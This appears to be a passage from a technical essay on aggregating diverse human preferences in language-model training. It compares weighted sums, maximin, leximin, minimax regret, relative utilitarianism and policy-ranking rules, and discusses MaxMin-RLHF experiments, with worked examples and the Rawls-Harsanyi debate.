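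Their remedy, the sign estimator, is a small change to the training loss. Standard training fits the percentage of people who prefer one response to another. The sign estimator only aims to rank the majority's choice higher in as many comparisons as possible. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that symmetry, the vote splits evenly when two responses have the same average utility, and otherwise the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility.

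Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. A language model estimated how each would choose between pairs of chatbot responses. The tastes were not symmetric, but the sign estimator still reduced the angle between the estimated and the true average taste from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 12% to 8%. When the researchers increased the variance of tastes twelvefold, the standard method ranked 18% of pairs wrongly and the sign estimator 11%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five clusters and fitted a reward to each, even though that method was given data on which choices came from the same person.

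These gains apply to a population whose members differ mostly by degree. The symmetry assumption excludes the harder case, in which a large group cares a little and a small group cares a lot. Aouad and colleagues' own motivating example is such a case. Suppose 70% of people value a response at 1, the other 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The response's average value is −2.3, but it wins about 51% of the comparisons because the majority chooses it 73% of the time. Both standard training and the sign estimator rank the response above the alternative.

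## Maximising the utility of the worst-off group

Even a perfectly estimated weighted sum lets one group's gains offset another group's losses, however little utility the losing group has left. In the three-response example, weighting the groups by their shares without a KL penalty selects A, and group 2 gets nothing. Maximin over groups instead chooses the policy that maximises the expected utility of the worst-off group, $\min_g U_g(\pi)$, whatever the groups' shares. If the developer split group 2 into two groups with identical tastes, the maximin choice would stay the same, whereas a rule that weights every group equally would give those tastes two thirds of the total weight.

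### Why a lottery beats the best single response

The best single response is C, which gives group 1 a utility of 0.6 and group 2 a utility of 0.5, because A leaves group 2 with nothing and B leaves group 1 with nothing. A lottery between C and B can raise the lower utility above 0.5. Suppose the policy gives C with probability $c$ and B otherwise. Group 1's expected utility is then $0.6c$ and group 2's is $1 - 0.5c$. These are equal when $c = 10/11$, which gives each group 6/11, or about 0.545.

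To check that no lottery does better, take any probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three responses and average the groups' utilities with weights 5/11 and 6/11:

$$\tfrac{5}{11}(a + 0.6c) + \tfrac{6}{11}(b + 0.5c) = \tfrac{5}{11}a + \tfrac{6}{11}b + \tfrac{6}{11}c \;\le\; \tfrac{6}{11}.$$

An average is never below the smallest of the numbers in it, so the worse-off group cannot get more than 6/11.

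Mixing B with C helps because a different group is worst off under each. If the same group were worst off under every response, a lottery would give that group an average of its utilities, which cannot exceed its utility under its best single response. The maximin lottery gives the population a lower average utility (0.545) than C (0.56) or A (0.6).

A real model answers many prompts, and $U_g$ averages over all of them, so a group's gains on one topic can offset its losses on another. Suppose half of all prompts are like the example and the other half are the same but with the two groups' utilities swapped. A model that always gives the compromise then provides each group with an average utility of $(0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55$. That is slightly more than the 6/11 from solving each prompt separately, and it requires no randomising. But averaging can also hide a topic on which the model serves one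 group very badly, so a developer has to decide whether the minimum applies to the whole policy or to each topic.

Maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off group. Leximin (lexicographic maximin) refines it by breaking ties. It first compares two policies by the utility of their worst-off groups. If those are equal, it compares the second-worst-off groups, and so on. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* compares a distribution that gives three people 6, 6 and 2 with one that gives them 55, 5 and 2. Maximin ranks the two equally because the lowest number in both is 2. Leximin ranks the first higher because 6 is more than 5, even though the first totals 14 and the second totals 62. The three-response example has only one maximin lottery, so leximin chooses it too.

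### An adversary who picks the weights

The weights 5/11 and 6/11 in the proof come from the minimax theorem. The lowest of several utilities is also the lowest weighted average that anyone could make from them, because an adversary who wants a low average puts all the weight on the worst-off group. We can therefore write maximin as a game between a developer, who picks the policy, and an adversary, who picks nonnegative group weights that add up to 1. By the theorem, the order of play makes no difference:

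$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda} \sum_g \lambda_g U_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\max_{\pi} \sum_g \lambda_g U_g(\pi).$$

On the right-hand side, the adversary chooses the weights first, and the developer then maximises the weighted sum. With weight $\lambda$ on group 1, A, B and C are worth $\lambda$, $1-\lambda$ and $0.5 + 0.1\lambda$, as before. The adversary chooses $\lambda$ to make the largest of these values as small as possible. Below $\lambda = 5/11$, the largest is B's value, which falls as $\lambda$ rises. Just above 5/11, the largest is C's value, which rises with $\lambda$. The adversary therefore chooses $\lambda = 5/11$, where B and C are both worth 6/11 and A is worth 5/11.

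The maximin lottery therefore maximises the weighted sum with weights 5/11 and 6/11, but so does every other mixture of B and C, including always giving B. A developer who knew only the right weights could choose B, which leaves group 1 with nothing.

The KL penalty removes this ambiguity. The penalised objective is $\min_g U_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For fixed weights, its solution is the familiar exponential formula, and putting that solution back into the objective leaves the adversary with the problem

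$$\min_{\lambda}\; \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_g \lambda_g u_g(y)\Big).$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $\lambda_g$ is group $g$'s expected utility under the current policy. The adversary can therefore lower the total by moving weight from a group that is doing well to one that is doing badly. This continues until all the groups with positive weight have the same utility and no other group has less. With the resulting weights $\lambda^*$, the policy is

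$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_g \lambda^*_g u_g(y)\Big).$$

For any $\beta$ above zero, there is exactly one optimal policy, provided the policy is unrestricted. If two different policies were both optimal, an equal mixture of them would give the worst-off group at least as much utility as the two policies do on average, with a smaller penalty than their average, so it would be better than both. The weights need not be unique, because two groups with identical utilities can split their combined weight in any proportion without changing the policy.

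With a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the example has these solutions.

| $\beta$ | Group 1's weight | A | B | C | Each group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.448 | 31% | 35% | 34% | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 0.492 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0.522 |
| 0.01 | 0.475 | under 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 0.545 |
| No penalty | 0.455 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.545 |

The groups get equal utilities in every row, but the weights that achieve this depend on $\beta$, the reference policy and the available responses. A developer therefore cannot work them out once and reuse them.

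### What maximin gives up

Harsanyi's premises lead to a weighted sum, and maximin violates the premise that the social ranking must follow expected utility. Responses A and B each score zero under maximin because each leaves one group with nothing. Independence, an axiom of expected utility, implies that a coin toss between two equally good responses is as good as either, but the toss scores 0.5 under maximin, higher than either response. Diamond wanted the toss to rank above both responses, which is impossible under a weighted sum that scores them equally.

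A developer could restore expected utility by taking the minimum for each response before averaging, so that the score of a policy is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\min_g u_g(y)]$. On this version C is best, with 0.5, and randomising never helps. But the Pareto condition now fails. A response worth 0.4 to both groups scores 0.4 and the coin toss between A and B scores zero, although both groups expect 0.5 from the toss and would prefer it. (Ordinary maximin respects only the weaker half of the Pareto condition. It never ranks a policy lower for being better for everyone, but it gives no credit for helping a group that is already ahead. Leximin does.)

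Because ordinary maximin breaks with expected utility, it does not fit the standard training recipe, in which one reward function scores every response. Suppose some reward $r$ ranked all policies as maximin does. A and B tie under maximin, so they would need equal rewards. A coin toss between them would then have the same expected reward, but maximin ranks the toss higher.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version for agents that act over many steps and collect several kinds of reward. If a single reward that depends only on the current situation and action ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining the rewards, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. They compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem, but proving it takes more than applying that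 theorem directly, because an agent can have infinitely many possible histories and its policies cannot produce every lottery over them.

It follows that one reward cannot express maximin unless one of the original rewards is the lowest under every policy, in which case the others never matter. Strictly, the statement needs another exception. Suppose group 2's utilities are always twice group 1's, and some policies give positive values and others negative ones. Neither group is always lowest, but both rank all policies the same way, so maximising either group's reward also maximises the minimum. This exception does not matter here because such groups have no conflict.

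This result is compatible with the KL-penalised formula, in which the maximin policy is the best policy for a single reward, $\sum_g \lambda^*_g u_g$. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, while the reward in the formula identifies only the best policy correctly. They chose the stricter test because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward must also compare imperfect ones correctly. The example without a penalty shows the danger of a reward that ranks policies incorrectly, since a developer who trained on the adversary's weights would see B achieve the highest possible score.

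### Rawls's case and Harsanyi's counterexamples

Rawls gives the best-known defence of prioritising the worst off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He denies that larger advantages for many can justify sacrifices by a few. His difference principle requires economic institutions to make the least advantaged class as well off as possible, within limits set by equal basic liberties and fair opportunity. He argues that people would choose these principles behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own talents, class or convictions. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they also cannot assign a probability to being any particular person.

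According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought it rational to prepare for the worst only under three conditions: people have little basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious choice guarantees an acceptable result that they care relatively little about exceeding, and every alternative could have an unacceptable result. He later relied mainly on the last two. The choice behind the veil also determines the rights and resources with which people make all their later choices. It is permanent, so someone who risks their freedom of religion for a chance of higher income, and loses that freedom, cannot choose again.

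These conditions support basic liberties and a guaranteed minimum, but not the difference principle. A society could protect liberties, provide a decent minimum income and then maximise average utility. Nobody would face an unacceptable result, so the third condition would fail. Rawls's main argument against such a society was reciprocity, since under the difference principle the better off never gain at the expense of the worse off. He also thought that people at the bottom could accept the principle without resentment or loss of self-respect, even if they knew why they were there. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for risky choices are "two very different things", and he defended the first without relying on the second.

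Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked both. He argued that a person who followed the rule for risky choices could never cross a street. He also imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of accepting the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin must stay in New York, however small the risk.

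Harsanyi's examples against maximin as a standard of fairness weigh a small benefit to somebody badly off against a large benefit to somebody else. In one, there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient. In another, society can pay for either advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or training that would bring a severely disabled person only a trivial improvement, and the principle requires the training. Harsanyi added that the principle would still favour the disabled person even if the expense deprived any number of others of higher education.

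Harsanyi also argued that anyone who follows maximin behaves as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person. That describes how maximin judges a fixed policy, but not always the policy it recommends. In the example, an observer with a 5/11 chance of being in group 1 and a 6/11 chance of being in group 2 would be content with the maximin lottery, and neither probability is extreme. But these probabilities depend on the options, and a believer in expected utility can fairly object to that. If C became worth 0.8 to group 1 instead of 0.6, group 1's weight would fall from 5/11 to 5/13, even though no one's chance of belonging to it had changed.

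Rawls replied in the 1974 paper that the counterexamples were on the wrong scale. His principle was "a macro not a micro principle", and was not meant for deciding how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi, who quotes the reply in a postscript, called it "singularly inept". He argued that a health service must decide whether scarce staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest, and that this choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people would have to be affected before one morality gave way to another.

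Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved cannot alone determine whether the difference principle applies, but Rawls had a better criterion available. Rawls's principles apply to what he called the basic structure of society: the constitution, the economic system and the family. These institutions are necessary for social cooperation and shape people's prospects from the start. Rawls also left support for people with severe permanent disabilities to separate principles of assistance, so Harsanyi's education examples fall outside the difference principle. But Rawls did not specify those separate principles, so Harsanyi's question about how much to spend remains unanswered.

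This defence offers little support for applying maximin to a chatbot's responses. A user who gets a poor reply can ask again or try another product, so the argument from permanent, unacceptable losses does not apply. A default policy reaches far more people than a single reply, but reach does not make something part of what Rawls calls the basic structure of society. Even religion is outside that structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because social cooperation does not generally require it. The case for maximin would be stronger if people had to rely on one model to obtain legal help or public benefits. The difference principle also concerns income, wealth and positions of power rather than utility, so it does not cover how satisfied users are with an answer.

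Rawls's arguments about reciprocity and resentment apply more easily. A developer who always gives A has to tell group 2 that it gets nothing because the other group is larger, which is hard to accept in a product meant for everybody. But Harsanyi also used this argument against Rawls, since everyone except the worst off could complain about a rule that gave the worst off undue priority. In the antibiotic case, the healthy patient's complaint would be serious.

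Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not about a technical point of decision theory. Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances expresses the ideal of an impersonal judge who adds up everyone's utility, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity. If so, a developer cannot choose between their positions by asking which decision rule is rational. Chakraborty and colleagues bypass Rawls's argument and take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. Harsanyi thought that maximin and utilitarianism would recommend similar policies in most situations, so maximin is best judged by the cases in which they differ.

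### A tiny gain for a few

A case like Harsanyi's is easy to construct for an AI model. Suppose 99% of users belong to group 1 and 1% to group 2, and the model can give one of two responses.

| Response | Utility for group 1 (99%) | Utility for group 2 (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Maximin chooses E, because 0.31 is more than 0.30. Group 1 loses 0.58 so that group 2 can gain 0.01, and the population's average utility falls from 0.894 to 0.320. Leximin makes the same choice. Randomising between the responses doesn't help, because group 2 is worse off than group 1 under both. This is also the situation in which a single reward, group 2's own, can express maximin.

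The KL penalty makes the result less extreme. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives D and E equally often, the maximin policy gives E about 52% of the time, because a difference of 0.01 in group 2's utility moves the policy only slightly away from the reference. But group 1's strong preference for D still has no influence. Under share weights with the same penalty, the policy would give D more than 99% of the time.

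One remedy is to guarantee every group a minimum utility and maximise the average beyond that, a mixed arrangement that Rawls found hard to argue against. With a floor of 0.25, D is acceptable and wins. In the three-response example, a floor of 0.4 under share weights leads to A 20% of the time and C 80%, which gives group 1 a utility of 0.68 and group 2 exactly 0.4. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward cannot express this kind of rule either, except in trivial cases. Somebody also has to set the floor, and Rawls expected continual disagreement about its level. Still, a developer who dislikes the choice of E has reason to prefer a floor to maximin, because a floor protects people from very bad results without giving absolute priority to even the smallest gains for the worst-off group.

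### A group that nothing can satisfy

Suppose the example with responses A, B and C also includes a third group, whose members think a chatbot should not discuss the subject at all, so all three responses are worth zero to them. The lowest utility is then zero whatever the model does. Maximin therefore treats every policy as equally good, including one that always gives A, and no longer protects the other two groups. With a KL penalty, training has no effect, because the adversary puts all the weight on group 3, whose utility never changes, and the best policy is then the reference policy.

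Leximin solves this version of the problem. The worst-off group gets the same utility under every sensible policy, so leximin ranks those policies by the utility of the next-worst-off group. This again selects C with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11.

The solution fails if group 3 has even a slight preference. Suppose A is worth 0.01 to its members and the other responses are still worth nothing to them. Maximin and leximin now both choose A with probability 100/101 and B with probability 1/101, which gives groups 2 and 3 a utility of about 0.0099 each. Group 2 loses almost all its utility in exchange for a very small gain to group 3. Group 3 gets 99% of the highest utility it could get from any policy, while group 2 gets 1%. Both rules still treat the two groups as equally badly off, because they don't compare each group's utility with the highest it could get.

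## Comparing one group's reward with another's

The weighted sum and maximin both assume that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one group as for another. The three-response example used a common scale, but a developer has to estimate real utilities from people's choices. Those choices can show which response a group prefers and how consistently it does so, but not the zero point or unit of the group's utility scale.

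### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so a developer can add a constant to all of a group's rewards for a given prompt, and a different constant for each prompt, without changing the fit. With a single reward, this does not change the trained policy, because the constant multiplies every term in the policy's formula by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

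The unit is mixed up with comparison sharpness. The choices of group $g$ reveal only the product of its sharpness $\eta_g$ and the difference in utility. The fitted reward is

$$r_g(x,y) = \eta_g\,u_g(x,y) + b_g(x),$$

where $b_g(x)$ is the arbitrary constant. A group that answers carelessly gets small reward differences, exactly as if it cared less. Disagreement within a group also shrinks the differences, just as it does in a pooled reward. At the other extreme, a group that always chooses the same way has no finite fitted reward, because the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The size of its rewards then depends on when training stops or on how heavily the developer penalises large rewards.

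These arbitrary choices affect the example as follows.

| Group 2's utilities | Equally weighted sum | Maximin lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | C | B 1/11, C 10/11 |
| Halved | A | B 7/17, C 10/17 |
| Reduced by 0.2 | C | B 3/11, C 8/11 |

If we halve group 2's utilities, a lottery that gives C with probability $c$ and B otherwise is worth $0.6c$ to group 1 and $0.5-0.25c$ to group 2. These are equal at $c = 10/17$. Halving therefore helps group 2 under maximin, raising its utility on the original scale from 0.545 to 0.706, while group 1's falls to 0.353. Under the weighted sum, halving reduces group 2's utility to zero, because it has the same effect as changing the weights from one half each to 2/3 for group 1 and 1/3 for group 2. Subtracting 0.2 instead lowers the sum equally for every response, so it doesn't change the choice.

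### What one answer per person hides

The problem also affects pooled comparisons, which do not in general reveal average utility. Halpern and colleagues report that win rates reliably identify the response with the highest average utility only if the probability of preferring one response to another rises linearly with the difference in their utilities. They also note that the time people take to answer can indicate how strong their preference is, although groups may also differ in how fast they read.

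Under stronger assumptions, a developer can learn more about the population's preferences. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each person by a vector of how much they value each feature of a response. It assumes that people always pick the response with the higher utility and that the developer can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the average of these vectors and so maximise average utility. It does not show how widely utilities vary around that average, so the developer cannot use it to apply a rule that penalises inequality.

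If everyone in a population has an exact opposite, every comparison splits 50–50, whether the population consists of two camps divided over religion or of people whose tastes point in all directions. Asking each person two well-chosen questions distinguishes these cases, because a person's first answer determines their second if there are two camps but doesn't help predict it if tastes are scattered. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of tastes. But they give every person's taste vector the same length, which assumes that nobody has stronger preferences overall than anybody else.

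A reward fitted to even one person's choices can misrepresent what that person values. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who hold several priorities that they cannot trade off. Someone torn between two important values and someone who doesn't care may both choose arbitrarily when forced to pick, and the fitted reward difference is then near zero for both. Some priorities also concern the model's behaviour as a whole. A person who wants equal treatment of all religions cannot express this by comparing two replies to one prompt, because the better reply depends on what the model tells other users.

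### Which comparisons each rule needs

Economists worked out in the 1970s which comparisons of utility each rule requires. They listed the changes to people's utility numbers that should make no difference, then found the rules that give the same ranking after every such change.

Suppose first that the zero and unit of each group's utility scale are arbitrary. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utilities are then no more useful than rankings if the social ranking of two options depends only on the groups' utilities for those two. If a group's utilities for A and C are 1 and 0.6, rescaling can turn them into 100 and 0, or any other pair with A higher, so only their order is meaningful. Kenneth Arrow's theorem then applies. With three or more options, the only rules that always give a consistent ranking and respect unanimous preferences are dictatorships, in which one group's strict preferences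 always prevail.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, asked which rules become possible when some comparisons between people are allowed. They kept the independence and Pareto conditions and added anonymity, which means that swapping people's names doesn't change the result. If people's scales share a unit but not a zero, only the unweighted sum satisfies all three conditions. The comparison of A and C in the example shows how the argument works, with each group treated as one person.

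1. A gives the utilities (1, 0) and C gives (0.6, 0.5). Under the three conditions the order within each list is irrelevant, so sort them into (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.6).
2. Each position's zero is arbitrary, so subtract 0.6 from the second number in both lists. This leaves (0, 0.4) and (0.5, 0).
3. Sort again into (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.5), and subtract 0.4 from the second number in both. This leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.1).
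4. Nobody now prefers A and somebody prefers C, so by the Pareto condition C is better.

Each subtraction lowers both totals equally, so the response with the higher total always wins.

Now suppose that levels of utility can be compared between people but gains cannot, so applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utility must leave the ranking unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that leximin is then the only rule that also meets two further mild conditions. The first is that people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking. The second excludes leximin's mirror image, which favours the best off. Summing utilities satisfies both conditions too, so it differs from leximin only in the comparisons it uses.

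In their later survey *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) credit the economist Kevin Roberts with the best explanation of the method and extend it to many other rules. The table shows how these results apply to groups.

| Rule | Needs a shared unit | Needs a shared zero |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | No |
| Maximin over groups | Yes, for lotteries | Yes |
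| Nash product | No | No |
| Majority comparison | No | No |

Once lotteries over responses are available, maximin requires both groups' utilities to be measured in the same unit. Squaring both groups' utilities preserves the order of their levels, so C remains the best single response, but the best lottery becomes a coin toss between A and B.

The Nash product multiplies the groups' gains over a fixed fallback, called the disagreement point. Halving one group's utilities halves the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The fallback is a third option that affects how any two others compare. This violates the independence condition, which is how the rule avoids dictatorship. Majority comparison avoids dictatorship because it doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. One majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

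Learning a separate reward for each group does not show how one group's rewards compare with another's. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population ranks three options in one order and the other half ranks them in reverse. When the two halves' comparisons are pooled, every pair of options is tied, so the pooled data cannot identify the middle option as a compromise. With separate rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for each half's first, second and third choices, maximin and the Nash product both choose the middle option. But the example assumes that both halves' rewards have the same range. If one half's rewards were half as large, the maximin lottery would no longer always choose the middle option.

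### Gains and regrets

A developer can set each group's zero point by measuring the group's gain over the reference policy, $U_g(\pi) - U_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Any constant added to a group's utilities appears in both terms and cancels. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, the lottery with the highest minimum gain gives B 6% of the time and C otherwise, and each group gains about 0.03. The unit still matters, since halving group 2's utilities raises B's share to 8%.

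This repair assumes that the reference policy is a fair starting point. If it always gave A, any change would make group 1 worse off, so the rule would keep A. This is a serious drawback when the starting model already leans towards one group. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, for example, leaned towards secular values.

Another approach measures how far each group falls short of its own best policy. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for decisions under uncertainty, chooses the policy that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

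$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\;R_g(\pi), \qquad R_g(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_g(\pi') - U_g(\pi).$$

Without a KL penalty, regret is the alignment gap that Chakraborty and colleagues studied. In the three-response example, each group's best policy is worth 1 to that group, so minimax regret and maximin choose the same lottery. They differ in the cases where maximin gave poor results. When 99% of users would lose 0.58 so that 1% could gain 0.01, minimax regret chooses the majority's response, D, about 98% of the time. When a third group values A at 0.01 and everything else at zero, its regret can never exceed 0.01, so it doesn't affect the result, and minimax regret again chooses B with probability 1/11 and C with probability 10/11.

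Minimax regret still requires the groups' utilities to share a unit. If a developer halves group 2's utilities in the original example, the minimax-regret policy is to output A 3/13 of the time and C 10/13 of the time. This hurts group 2, because minimax regret treats a group with small utilities as having little at stake. The same change helped group 2 under maximin, which treats such a group as badly off.

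Regret also depends on responses that the model never gives. Adding a response F, worth 1.1 to group 1 and −1 to group 2, raises group 1's best possible utility to 1.1, so its regret under every other response rises by 0.1. Under the rule, the model now always gives C, never B or F.

### Giving every group the same range

Relative utilitarianism, the rule to which Peitler and Schlag's axioms led, fixes the zero and the unit together. It adds up the groups' utilities with equal weights after scaling each group's range to 0–1:

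$$\tilde u_g(y) = \frac{u_g(y) - \min_z u_g(z)}{\max_z u_g(z) - \min_z u_g(z)}.$$

Halving a group's utilities or subtracting a constant from them now has no effect. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had derived the rule earlier. d'Aspremont and Gevers explain that Dhillon and Mertens replaced Arrow's independence condition with a weaker one. Under it, other options may affect how two options compare, unless those other options are redundant. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options gives everybody the same utilities as that option, so it cannot extend the range of anyone's utilities.

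Arrow objected that adding an option everyone considers worst can change the winner. Suppose the model could also give a response worth −1 to group 1 and −0.1 to group 2. Group 1's range doubles, so the scaled differences between its other responses halve. The scaled totals become 1.09 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.35 for C, and B replaces C as the winner. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection is weaker if the set of options already includes the worst outcome imaginable. For a language model, that might be gibberish or abuse. Each group's scores for ordinary replies could then fall within a small part of its range, and a group that especially hated gibberish would lose influence over which ordinary reply wins.

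Scaling every group's utilities to the same range also assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. After scaling, the third group's 0.01 for A becomes 1, and A has the highest sum. If a developer applies maximin to the scaled utilities instead, the model chooses A and B with equal probability. Group 2 then gets half of its best possible utility, compared with 1% under maximin on the original numbers. The third group has no effect on the minimax regret solution. Which method is appropriate depends on whether 0.01 reflects a weak preference or an odd unit, and a developer cannot determine that from comparisons alone.

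### Win rates and training losses

Some objectives avoid utilities by using numbers that training already produces. One is a group's win rate, the chance that its members prefer the policy's response to the reference policy's. It lies between 0 and 1, and one half means no improvement. But it doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Against a reference policy that gives each response equally often, C has a win rate of one half in both groups, and so does a coin toss between A and B. Maximin over win rates therefore ranks the two equally, although C gives group 1 a higher utility than the coin toss does and group 2 the same. Also, if everyone in two groups likes a new policy better but one group answers carelessly, that group's win rate will be closer to one half and it will appear worse served.

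Training for the group with the highest loss has a similar flaw. Suppose a group's members choose the response they like better 75% of the time. Even a model that predicts this probability exactly has an average Bradley-Terry loss of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for a group whose members do so 95% of the time. Training will therefore keep concentrating on the less consistent group even when there is nothing left to learn about its preferences. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss corrects for this, but the developer has to estimate that loss.

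### Ranking whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) compares ranks instead of utilities. Each group ranks all possible policies, and its score for a policy is the fraction of all policies that it likes no better than that one. There are infinitely many policies, so the method measures this fraction by volume. With three responses, the policies form a triangle with A, B and C at its corners, and the score is a share of the triangle's area. Changing the zero or unit of a group's utility scale doesn't change its ranking, so its scores stay the same.

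One of their rules, quantile fairness, makes the lowest score as high as possible. In the example, a lottery that gives C with probability $c$ and B otherwise scores $0.6c^2$ for group 1 and $1 - 0.5c^2$ for group 2. The scores are equal when C's probability is about 95%, and each group then likes the lottery at least as well as 54.5% of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, some policy scores at least $1/e$, or about 37%, with every group. The policy at the centre of the space achieves this whatever the groups prefer. For a single prompt, it is the lottery that gives every response equally often.

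Another rule, the proportional veto core, lets any set of people rule out a share of policies equal to their share of the population. In the example, group 1 can rule out its least favourite 60% of policies and group 2 its least favourite 40%. The Pareto-optimal policies that remain are C alone and mixtures of C with up to about 11% A.

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspector who could check only one of five warehouses at a time. Ten agents cared about different warehouses, and their rewards had randomly different scales. The Gini index of inequality, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.06 under quantile fairness, 0.20 under the sum of rewards and 0.21 under leximin. However, the researchers calculated the index after scaling everyone's results to run from 0 to 1, while the sum and leximin used the raw rewards. The experiment shows that arbitrary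 units can do harm, but not that ranking by volume is better than scaling the rewards first.

Volume also depends on how one lists the responses. Adding an exact copy of A to the example would turn the area calculation into a three-dimensional volume calculation, and quantile fairness would mix C with some A instead of B. The problem is worse for a language model because most possible policies produce gibberish, so a policy could rank above nearly all of them for every group and still serve one group badly.

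## Training a model for its worst-served group

Besides the maximin formula and a common scale, a developer training for the worst-served group has to work out who belongs to which group, estimate how well the current model serves each one, and change the target whenever a different group becomes the worst served. MaxMin-RLHF does this in two stages. Chakraborty and colleagues published it in 2024 together with their theorem about single rewards, and later work uses it as a baseline.

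### From unlabelled users to a policy

The first stage starts from comparisons that record which user made them but not which group the user belongs to. The developer chooses a number of clusters and gives each cluster $k$ its own reward model $r_k$. An expectation-maximisation algorithm then alternates between sorting the users and fitting the models. To sort them, it puts each user $h$ in the cluster whose reward model makes that user's choices most likely:

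$$k(h) = \arg\max_k \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_h} \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons that the user made. Each reward model then trains on the comparisons of the users now in its cluster, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The two steps repeat until the process settles.

Sorting people into clusters is unreliable when they have made few comparisons. Suppose two clusters have opposite tastes and people choose in line with their own cluster 73% of the time. Even if both reward models are exactly right, someone who makes three comparisons is assigned to the wrong cluster about 18% of the time. With 15 comparisons, the figure is about 3%.

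The second stage trains the policy. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward minus the KL penalty, then makes one update towards the reward of the group with the lowest value. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. In the maximin game, this means the adversary puts all the weight on one group at a time. The result can still be a compromise, because the effects of many small updates accumulate. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, an idealised policy would settle where about 49% of the updates serve group 1 and 51% serve group 2, matching the adversary's weights.

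The algorithm compares the groups' fitted rewards directly, but each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If group 2's model scored every response 1 point lower, group 2 would look worse off under every policy. All the updates would then serve group 2, and the trained model would give B 99% of the time.

### What the first tests can support

The two groups in the GPT-2 film-review experiment wanted compatible things, so it shows little about conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with preferences that are harder to reconcile, using Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They set up three pairs of groups, with 40 users in each group, 30 of whom were used for training. GPT-4 again played the users, following a different instruction for each group. The sorting algorithm had every user in the right cluster after four rounds, though the opposite instructions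 made this easy.

GPT-4 also judged the trained models on 50 test prompts. The table shows how often it preferred each model's response to the original Tulu2-7B's when judging by a group's instruction. The pooled models each learned a single reward from users mixed in the ratio shown, with the second group of each pair as the minority.

| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
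|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a young pupil | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Only for doctoral students | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Very informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

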